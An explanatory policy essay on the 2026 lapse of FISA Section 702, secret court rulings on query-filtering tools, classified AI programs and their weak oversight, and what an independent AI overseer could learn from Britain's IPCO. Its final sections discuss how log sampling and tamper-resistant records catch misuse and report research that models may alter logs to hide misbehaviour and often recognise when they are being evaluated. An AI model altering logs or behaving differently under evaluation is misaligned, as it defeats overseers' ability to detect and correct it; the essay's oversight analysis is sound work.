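A transition rule in U.S. Congress' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2024) keeps each order, authorization and directive in force until its own expiration date, even if the law expires first. A directive is the government's instruction to a company to hand over messages. An email provider that received one in April 2026 under the March certification must keep complying until the directive expires, which could be as late as March 2027. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule as also preserving the FISA court's oversight and the old law's limits on collection and searches.

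Defense One (2026) asked whether agencies can still add foreign targets. They probably can, because a new target needs no new order if it falls in a category the court has already approved. A company that received its first directive after June 12 would have a stronger objection, because the rule refers to directives already issued.

When the March order expires, the government will generally have to return to traditional applications, which require probable cause for each target. The program collects the messages of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, while the FISA court receives only a few hundred applications, so most of the collection could not continue. On June 6 two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order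 might leave less oversight than Section 702 did. For example, XKeyscore already runs under a presidential order, and the FISA court does not review it.

### Must companies still comply?

The two leaders of the House Intelligence Committee doubted that the transition rule would be enough. Rick Crawford, its Republican chairman, said companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Jim Himes, its senior Democrat, said no court had tested whether a certification alone could keep the program going.

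Crawford's concern conflicts with the text of the transition rule, under which the liability protections continue to apply to any directive. A company that stops complying risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

Himes was nearly wrong too, because the FISA court had already ruled on a similar case. Yahoo received its directives in 2007 under a law that had expired by the time the court ruled on them in 2008. The judge held that the directives remained valid and that the court could still enforce them. The court of review upheld the result without addressing that point, so Himes could fairly say that no higher court had settled it. Congress has since strengthened the statutory wording.

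Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, conceded that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but told NPR that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could avoid. The government could lose intelligence if a company refused to comply even briefly, and the lapse came as the World Cup was starting and three weeks before the country's 250th anniversary. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that the FISA court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge and would probably need less.

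Senator Ron Wyden had the opposite worry, that large technology companies were too eager for the administration's favor to contest unlawful demands. In an April letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) argued that the law relies partly on the companies to do so.

### What the judge reportedly found

The public knows the March ruling only through anonymous sources, lawmakers' letters and a few official phrases. Reports agree that the judge objected to filtering tools, which analysts use to narrow down search results.

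An earlier ruling had dealt with a similar tool. In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers learned that an FBI filter let agents search for Americans' messages without recording a reason or getting the approval Congress had just required. The Department later told the court it had switched the tool off in early 2025. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relied on press reports for the newer ruling, the FBI then used another such filter, and the NSA and CIA had similar ones.

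Exactly how the tools work is secret, but a simplified example shows the problem. Suppose an FBI agent searches for a foreign businessman's email address and gets 3,000 messages. To search for one of his American customers, the agent would have to write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. But if the agent can filter the 3,000 results by the customer's name, the agent can find the same messages without doing either.

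The government did not count this as a query, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Daily Herald. Its position has some force, since the filter in the example shows only results that the first search had already returned. But Congress imposed the safeguards to control when agents pick out an American's messages, and an agent who filters by name is doing that.

Accounts of the remedy differ. CyberScoop reported that when the agencies use a filter to look for information on Americans, they must count it as a query. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that the agencies may not use the filters to examine the messages of particular people in contact with foreigners. Both could be true if the judge banned the filters only until the agencies applied the query rules to them.

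According to The Washington Times (2026), the administration told Congress that the court had found the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". This wording suggests that the government had described the tools to the judge, who then disagreed about the law. If so, the ruling resembles the court's 2018 decision on the FBI's record-keeping more than the cases in which an agency hid or overlooked a violation.

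Wyden described the ruling much more severely. In April he wrote that the court had "found major compliance problems" that the administration had not fixed. By June he was calling them serious abuses. He has read the opinion, but he was also using it to argue for his own bill. Thomas Massie, a Republican opponent of the program, read it too and said it raised serious concerns about the FBI. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) notes that Wyden's warning about a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702 is a separate matter.

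The Justice Department planned to appeal, according to Nextgov's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), but Wyden wrote a few days after the first press reports that the department was still deciding. No result of an appeal was public by early December.

If the reports are right, the official counts of U.S.-person queries are too low, including the FBI's 2025 total, which the Board's staff cited in their April report. The steep fall in the counts since 2023 may then be partly due to a change in how agents searched. A rule requiring court approval would also create more work than the official count implies, though outsiders cannot estimate how much more.

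### The missed deadline

The government had 180 days to declassify and release the ruling. It had met that deadline the year before, publishing the March 18, 2025 ruling on September 12, according to ODNI. This time the deadline was September 13, and Clayton's office was responsible for meeting it. Eleven days later, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the office had released nothing.

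Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked Clayton and the Attorney General to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had already requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act on October 7. The intelligence office agreed on October 15 to handle the request quickly, but then did not answer two emails asking about its progress.

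EPIC sued on November 24 in the federal trial court in Washington. Four days later, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the ruling was still unpublished. A judge could order the office to respond, but the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified passages, so EPIC could win and still receive a heavily censored text.

EPIC called the court's order "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". The government is therefore relying on the order to compel companies to cooperate, while it keeps the judge's criticisms of the program secret.

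### The push to renew before January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and some supporters of the program want to renew it before the new members arrive in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

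On November 20, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also supported early renewal. Wyden opposed it without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them. Both articles clearly favor the reformers, but their account of the timing matches Himes's own.

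Supporters of renewal mainly argue that the program is valuable. The government says it supplies a large share of the President's daily intelligence brief, and Trump says it protects troops abroad. Supporters can also argue that a renewed statute is better for oversight than an executive order, because it would keep the yearly court review and the audits that Congress required in 2024.

Wyden's bill would require a warrant for access to Americans' messages, except in emergencies. He argues that supporters have shown that the collection is valuable, but never that a warrant rule would make it less so. More recently, he has questioned the FBI's internal controls, because he considers its two most recent deputy directors too partisan to be trusted to approve searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects. These searches more than tripled in 2025, and the FBI would not explain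 why. Wyden gave no totals, so the increase could be a few searches or a great many.

The Justice Department's inspector general also found that the FBI kept no complete record of the requests that reached the deputy director. According to Wyden, the FBI refused to start a spreadsheet because doing so would take more resources. Without a record of refusals, an auditor can't tell whether the deputy director ever turns down a request.

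The reformers have the better case on Americans' messages, because the controls Congress chose in 2024 instead of a warrant requirement rely on the FBI to record its own searches. But a warrant rule would need a definition of "query" that covers filters, or agents could use them to avoid a judge's review, as they did to avoid a supervisor's.

Waiting until January would not interrupt collection. The new Congress would have about ten weeks before the March order expires, but another deadlock then would have much more serious consequences than the one in June.

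### Voting without the ruling

The March opinion was still classified when the Justice Department delivered it to Congress in April. Demand Progress, which campaigns for surveillance reform, complained that month that almost no members could read it. Massie's account shows that at least some members could.

On April 30, Wyden read into the Senate record a letter from Cotton and Warner asking the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, described the letter as a promise to release the opinion, but the administration refused. On June 3, two days before the Senate vote, Wyden (2026) told senators that he had left a classified summary in the Senate's secure office and urged them and their cleared staff to read it.

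Members who made the trip could learn the judge's findings, but they could not discuss them in open debate or tell voters how the findings had affected their decision. The 180-day deadline would not have helped them even if the government had met it, because it fell three months after the June votes. Congress had set the law to expire in the spring, soon after the court's yearly ruling, without requiring the government to publish that ruling first. Legislators therefore had to vote on renewing the program when most of them had probably not read the court's latest findings.

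## 2023 to 2026: classified AI programs and who checks them

Section 702 requires a court ruling every year, and the government must publish as much of each important ruling as it can. Classified AI programs have no comparable requirements. No court approves them as AI programs, Congress has passed only scattered provisions about them, and the main rules come from presidential memoranda. President Biden signed one in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with one that directs agencies to adopt AI faster and forbids fewer uses.

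### What officials and companies have confirmed

The best-documented military program is Project Maven, which the Defense Department started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of the command responsible for the Middle East told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. She said people checked the software's suggestions.

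Language models reached secret networks soon afterwards. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies on a Top Secret network cut off from the internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for classified work. A month later the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CIA officials have also described a chatbot that helps analysts search and summarize public information.

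Officials have described their defenses against hacking more fully than their own attacks. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to protect American AI systems. In his memorandum, Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help hackers, and the Energy Department to test whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests companies' models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release.

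The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's replacement, orders the agencies to plan secure computing centers and a test range for national security AI, and to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks. Agencies may also customize commercial models or build their own.

No public list shows which models run on secret networks, how often they make mistakes, or which strikes and intelligence reports depended on them. The White House budget office requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Officials choose which programs to confirm, so the known ones may not be typical.

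### The rules of October 2024

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, set out a general strategy for AI in national security. At nearly 40 pages, it was the most comprehensive statement of US policy on the subject so far, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. A companion framework contained the detailed limits. It banned agencies from using AI to do certain things, including:

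- tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- removing human control over steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The framework allowed other "high-impact" uses under extra safeguards. For example, an agency that wanted a model to help label people as suspected terrorists first had to assess the risks and benefits, test the model in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. Once the model was in use, the agency had to train its operators, keep a person responsible for decisions and watch for declining performance.

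Each agency had a chief AI officer to supervise this work. The officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year by giving a written reason, such as that following it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies also had to send the President's national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses every year.

These rules had weaknesses. Several bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, which the law already forbade. The official who granted waivers worked for the agency that wanted them, and the inventories went to the White House rather than to an independent overseer. Before Trump took office, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that a President could also cancel all the rules with a signature.

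### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

Trump's memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the companion framework, but that was the most important associated guidance, so it has almost certainly lapsed too.

| | October 2024 rules | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A detailed list | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
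| Riskier permitted uses | Listed, with extra safeguards | No list; testing for AI systems in general |
| Nuclear decisions | Human control required | Not mentioned |
| Inventories | Yearly, to the White House | Not mentioned; a later policy must include "reporting requirements" |
| Waivers | An agency may skip a safeguard for up to a year | An agency may keep a supplier that has repeatedly violated the policy for up to a year |
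| Who answers for compliance | Agency heads, with chief AI officers | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

Some limits do not depend on either memorandum. In December 2024 Congress declared as policy, without attaching a penalty, that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a President's nuclear decisions. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons still requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trump's memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach.

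A classified annex and a policy on governing AI in secret systems were due by the same date. The policy is supposed to follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include safeguards for high-impact AI, inventories and waivers, so the policy could restore much of the old framework. But the memorandum does not require the government to publish it. Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, in June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The committee is one of the policy's two authors, so the agencies that use the systems are helping to write their own rules.

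Reactions to the memorandum differed sharply. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said it "pays lip service" to civil liberties. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it and an executive order of June 2 as a turn toward caution after the administration had placed fairly few limits on companies. The two views are compatible because the memorandum is cautious about foreign theft, unreliable systems and suppliers that might withdraw them, but much less specific about what agencies may do to people.

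The administration argued that the earlier rules had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed adoption while rivals moved ahead. It also has a reasonable case for holding commanders responsible for the tools they use, since a long approval process can leave nobody clearly responsible. But someone has to find out what went wrong before a commander can be held responsible, and the memorandum gives no role to inspectors general, Congress or the Board.

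### A black box inside a black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, thinks AI makes secret programs harder to oversee, even for people with clearances. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she describes two barriers. Classification hides the program from the public, and the model may reach its results in a way its users cannot explain, so an overseer with a clearance may still not learn why the system did what it did.

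Deeks worries that officials will then find it harder to act lawfully and competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for mistakes. Inspectors found the errors in the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page because the bureau's files held facts that agents had left out. If a model had rated Page as a likely Russian agent, the files might have contained only his data and a score. The inspectors could have checked whether the data were accurate, but they might not have been able to tell which facts had produced the score.

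A skeptic could answer that people are opaque too. Horowitz did not get satisfactory explanations from the FBI's agents either. But a tester can run a model a thousand times and change one fact each time, which is not possible with an FBI agent. If removing a foreign-sounding name always lowers the score, the tester has found a problem without understanding the model's internal workings. The problem also predates AI. In 2009 the NSA's director admitted that no single person had fully understood the telephone records system, which used much simpler software.

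These are good replies, but they assume that the overseer can run the tests. That takes a copy of the model, realistic classified data, computing power and skilled staff. Judge Bates had none of these in 2011 and relied on the NSA to count its own bundled messages. Deeks's warning therefore applies most strongly to overseers who can only read documents and question officials. Trump's memorandum does not help them much, because it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but its definitions of those words do not require anyone to be able to explain a result.

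### Who can look inside

No overseer is responsible for classified AI as a whole. Who may examine a system depends on which agency runs it and for what purpose. The examples below are hypothetical.

| AI system | Inspector general | Congressional committees | The Board | FISA court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks terrorism suspects for analysts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses data the court oversees |
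| Proposes targets in a war with another state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finds ways into a foreign government's computers | Yes | Yes | No, unless the purpose is counterterrorism | Normally no |
| Summarizes messages collected under Section 702 | Yes | Yes | For counterterrorism | Yes, through the rules on searching and minimization |

Inspectors general have the broadest access. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA have jointly evaluated the NSA's use of AI, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2024 for records on the subject. But to protect national security, the Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general, as long as Congress is told. The CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence have similar powers. In January 2025, President Trump removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a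 dozen others.

The intelligence and armed services committees can hold closed hearings, demand documents and cut off money. The law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the Defense Department must notify Congress when it changes its autonomous weapons directive. But committee members usually learn about a system from the agency that wants money for it, and their staffs also oversee everything else the agencies do. After Trump signed his memorandum, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

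The Board had begun to work on AI before it lost its quorum. Besides its facial recognition study, it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024. Even with all five seats filled, it could not have demanded files on most military targeting or on cyber operations against a rival state.

The FISA court has a role only when an agency uses AI on surveillance the court oversees, but that role could soon matter a great deal. The law defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve messages from the collection. Suppose an analyst retrieves 3,000 messages sent to or from a foreign businessman, then asks a chatbot what the man's American customer has been saying. The analyst has not entered a new search term in the usual sense, but has still picked out an American's messages. The judge reportedly objected to filtering tools in March 2026 for much the same reason. A chatbot would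 be harder to audit than those tools because one question can cover many people without naming any of them.

The biggest gap is that nobody has to tell an outside overseer when a classified AI system fails, whereas the FISA court's rules require the government to report violations. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response", but none of its orders uses the term or requires an agency to report an incident to anyone. The loss of the yearly inventories makes this worse. An inspector general could have asked for the inventory and chosen a system to examine, but now must first find out that the system exists.

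### The supplier that said no

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set limits on the government's use of its AI that the government's own rules did not. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

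On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also said that surveillance law had not kept pace with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have ruled out this kind of surveillance.

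The Defense Department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which operations the military could carry out. This objection is serious because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the wording of the limits could also cause disputes during an operation.

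If the department did not want either use, however, the limits would have barely restricted it. It could have proposed clearer definitions or an exception for emergencies. Its insistence makes more sense if it wanted the government, rather than a supplier, to decide how the military uses AI. Trump's June memorandum later applied the same principle to every supplier. It bars companies from having the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

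Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

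Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Judge Karen Henderson, who also sits on the panel hearing LeBlanc's appeal, dissented. The majority asked whether the department had enough support for its fear, not whether Anthropic would have done so. Judges usually defer to the government on such predictions, as the FISA court did when officials called the telephone program vital.

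Anthropic acted as a check on secret programs in some ways that official overseers could not. It knew the technology better than most agencies and could refuse to sign a contract. It also made the dispute public, so voters learned that the government wanted broader terms for using AI in war and surveillance. Between 2006 and 2013, by contrast, no telephone company challenged an order to hand over calling records in bulk.

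But a supplier is a weak substitute for an overseer. It normally cannot see what an agency does with a model on a closed network, so it may never learn that the agency has broken the contract. It also has its own commercial interests, and the government can replace it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic had signed its $200 million Pentagon contract only in July 2025. Other companies have seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses, and under the June memorandum agencies are to buy advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers keeps the military from depending on one company, but it also makes any one company's objections easier to ignore.

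### Can the new auditors see classified work?

Four days after the appeals court ruled, Amodei sat at a White House table with President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which reports of the later meetings list as SpaceX, also signed. The accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models, as Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

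1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

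The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The September text had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

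Neither report of the December agreement mentions access to classified work. The companies could not grant it on their own, because the executive branch would have to give each auditor a security clearance and approve what the auditor saw. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the government's AI task force, so he is well placed to arrange this for the intelligence agencies, but no public commitment requires him to.

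Clearances would solve only part of the problem, because auditors under the accord would examine the companies' controls rather than the government's conduct. An auditor could find that a company had tested its model thoroughly before delivering it to the NSA, but would have no right to see which Americans' messages NSA analysts then asked the model to summarize, or whether the summaries were accurate.

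## Could an independent AI overseer do better?

Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors to examine the companies' own controls. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask how the NSA or the Defense Department uses a model, but there is no independent body whose main job is to do this. Congress could create one, and the history of the FISA court and the Board is relevant to most of the choices lawmakers would face.

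The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018, recommended in its 2021 final report that Congress strengthen the Board's oversight of AI in counterterrorism. It also called for independent centers to test national security AI that could affect Americans. In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union presented the Board as a model for overseeing national security AI more broadly. Ashley Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest systems like covert action, so that the President would have to approve them and notify Congress.

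The commission, Patel and Toomey all wrote before President Trump's removals left the Board with one member. Deeks's plan would survive such removals. Congress would at least learn that a system existed, but nobody would test the system on Congress's behalf.

### Britain's commissioner

Britain already has an overseer with many of the powers that the Board lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees surveillance by some 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* describes a rule called the "double lock", under which ministers and police chiefs cannot issue the more intrusive warrants until an independent Judicial Commissioner approves them. The same office later inspects how the agencies used their powers.

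The office, known as IPCO, carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Its thirteen Judicial Commissioners each work 80 days a year, roughly three times as long as a FISA court judge presides. They refused 13 applications that year and asked for more information about 93. For targeted interception they refused one application in 3,059, or 0.03 percent, almost exactly the FISA court's long-run rate. Neither rate is much evidence of how strict the judges are. The inspections are the more important difference, because the FISA court has no inspectors.

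British law also requires the commissioner to tell people about a serious error that harmed them, if telling them is in the public interest. No error met that test in 2024. Four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

These powers have not made the agencies reliably honest. In July 2026 a tribunal found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account" of its dealings with a neo-Nazi informer accused of attacking his partner (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*). MI5 had sworn that it never confirmed or denied the man's role, but one of its officers had disclosed that role to a BBC journalist. The government promised stronger oversight.

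### Access to the system as well as the files

In November 2023, inspectors from the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) noticed that some Foreign Office applications for permission to carry out otherwise unlawful activity abroad cited documents the inspectors had not seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over, the first time any public authority had refused the commissioner a document. In July 2024, the Foreign Secretary agreed that the documents fell outside the commissioner's remit.

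The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, then made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary released the documents in September. The change of minister may have mattered as much as the legal power. Still, Leveson could insist that his office, not the agency, decides which documents are relevant. The Board has a right to files but no similar power to enforce it.

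An AI overseer would need that right. It would also need the means to run the exact version of a model that the agency uses, and a complete list of systems, including ordinary software with AI features. IPCO has written its own definition of AI to include such features, so that its inspections cover a chatbot inside an office program.

Congress would also have to define the overseer's remit by what an AI system can do to people, because a remit like the Board's would exclude most military targeting. Britain has a similar gap, because IPCO examines AI only where an agency uses it with surveillance powers. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, argues that Britain's surveillance law leaves serious gaps in protecting people's rights when intelligence agencies use AI.

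### Experts and opponents

Judges Walton and Bates had to learn how the NSA's systems worked from the NSA. IPCO has a panel of outside technologists, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. Its members helped write the office's definition of AI, and in 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Sending experts on inspections is better than relying on briefings, because an expert can ask to see the log or the code behind an engineer's answer.

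Part-time advisers would probably not be enough to oversee frontier models, the most capable ones available. Testing these models takes weeks, and few people who can do it have a security clearance and would accept a government salary. An overseer could borrow staff from AI companies, but those staff might later have to judge a former employer's product. It could also borrow staff from the Commerce Department's AI testing center, though they answer to the administration whose programs they would examine.

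Expertise also has limits. In its report for 2025, IPCO disclosed that GCHQ had wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application made GCHQ's method for finding suspects unreliable. On five occasions, officers detained people at ports or airports and copied their devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. An AI system could fail in the same way even if every analyst followed the rules, so an overseer should check both whether each search was lawful and what happened to the people the system flagged.

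Someone should also have the job of arguing against the agency. An amicus at the FISA court depends on the judge for appointment and access. Congress could give an AI overseer a permanent advocate with the authority to request records, run tests and publish dissents. The advocate would be most useful on legal questions.

Leveson has shown that an overseer can reject an agency's legal reading without an advocate. MI5 and GCHQ had asked companies for communications data, such as who contacted whom, without a legal order. Under official guidance, agencies were not to invite such disclosures if the company would have to rely on an exemption from data protection law. The agencies argued that no exemption was needed because the public could learn from statutes that such sharing was possible. Leveson called it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to know that and found that both agencies had erred.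 He also accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, and the government deleted the rule in 2025. The agencies got the result they wanted, but the government had to change the rule publicly rather than reinterpret it in secret.

### A million searches

British agencies, like American ones, find most of their own errors. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. Much of the increase came from MI5's use of bulk personal datasets, large files that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. Errors there rose from 43 to 113 after MI5 began closer checks of the reasons its staff recorded, and most were typing mistakes. To tell whether a rising count reflects more errors or better checking, an overseer needs a sample that the agency did not choose.

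Suppose an agency uses a frontier model to search intercepted messages a million times in a year. An overseer picks 3,000 of the search records at random, and a reviewer who can recognize any violation reads each one.

If 0.1 percent of the searches break the rules, the log contains 1,000 violations. Each check has a 99.9 percent chance of landing on a proper search, so the chance that all 3,000 do is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 percent. The overseer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and would find three on average.

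Now suppose the agency follows the rules in every search but one, in which an official has the model read a political opponent's messages. The chance that the sample includes that search is 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 percent. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the overseer would have to check 950,000 records. Random sampling is therefore a very poor way to catch a rare abuse, though it measures common carelessness well.

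Both figures also assume that the log is complete and accurate. If someone altered the entries for half of the 1,000 violations to make them look proper, the chance of finding one would fall to 78 percent. If the agency ran the improper searches in a program it had never disclosed, the chance would be zero.

| State of the records | Chance of finding any of 1,000 violations | Chance of finding one grave misuse |
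|---|---|---|
| Complete and truthful | 95% | 0.3% |
| Half the violations altered | 78% | 0.3%, or zero if someone altered that record |
| Nine in ten violations altered | 26% | 0.3%, or zero if someone altered that record |
| Violations in an undisclosed program | Zero | Zero |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because the sample from the disclosed program would still show no problems and the overseer might report good news. The FISA court was in a similar position before it learned in 2011 about the NSA's bundled messages.

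To guard against altered logs, an overseer could have the system copy each record, at the moment of the search, to storage the overseer controls. Later changes would then be easy to spot. To catch records that were false or missing from the start, the overseer could arrange some improper searches and check whether the log records them correctly. If the agency's system were dropping one improper search in ten, 50 planted searches would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. This works only if whoever alters the log cannot tell the planted searches from real ones.

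With AI, the model itself might also alter the log. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article from the AI testing group METR, Rein (2026) argues that the systems that record a model's actions need the same protection as critical security equipment. He writes that models have so far been fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that the evidence they left in logs made recent incidents much easier to notice.

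Some activity may leave no usable log. IPCO expects that when British agencies examine datasets held by outside companies, auditing their access will often be technically impossible, or unwise because the records would show whom they were looking for. An American agency that ran a model on a supplier's computers might object to audits for the same reasons.

Sampling will not reveal an undisclosed program, but an overseer might find one through records that the program's managers do not control, such as supplier contracts, computing bills and requests for electricity. Employees also need a protected way to tell the overseer about a system missing from its list.

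### What AI makes harder and easier

In an afternoon, a model could make as many improper searches as a person might make in months. A yearly review is too slow to catch this in time, so an overseer would need alerts during the year and a rule requiring the agency to report serious failures within days.

Testing is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines frontier models before their release, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account of the study by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

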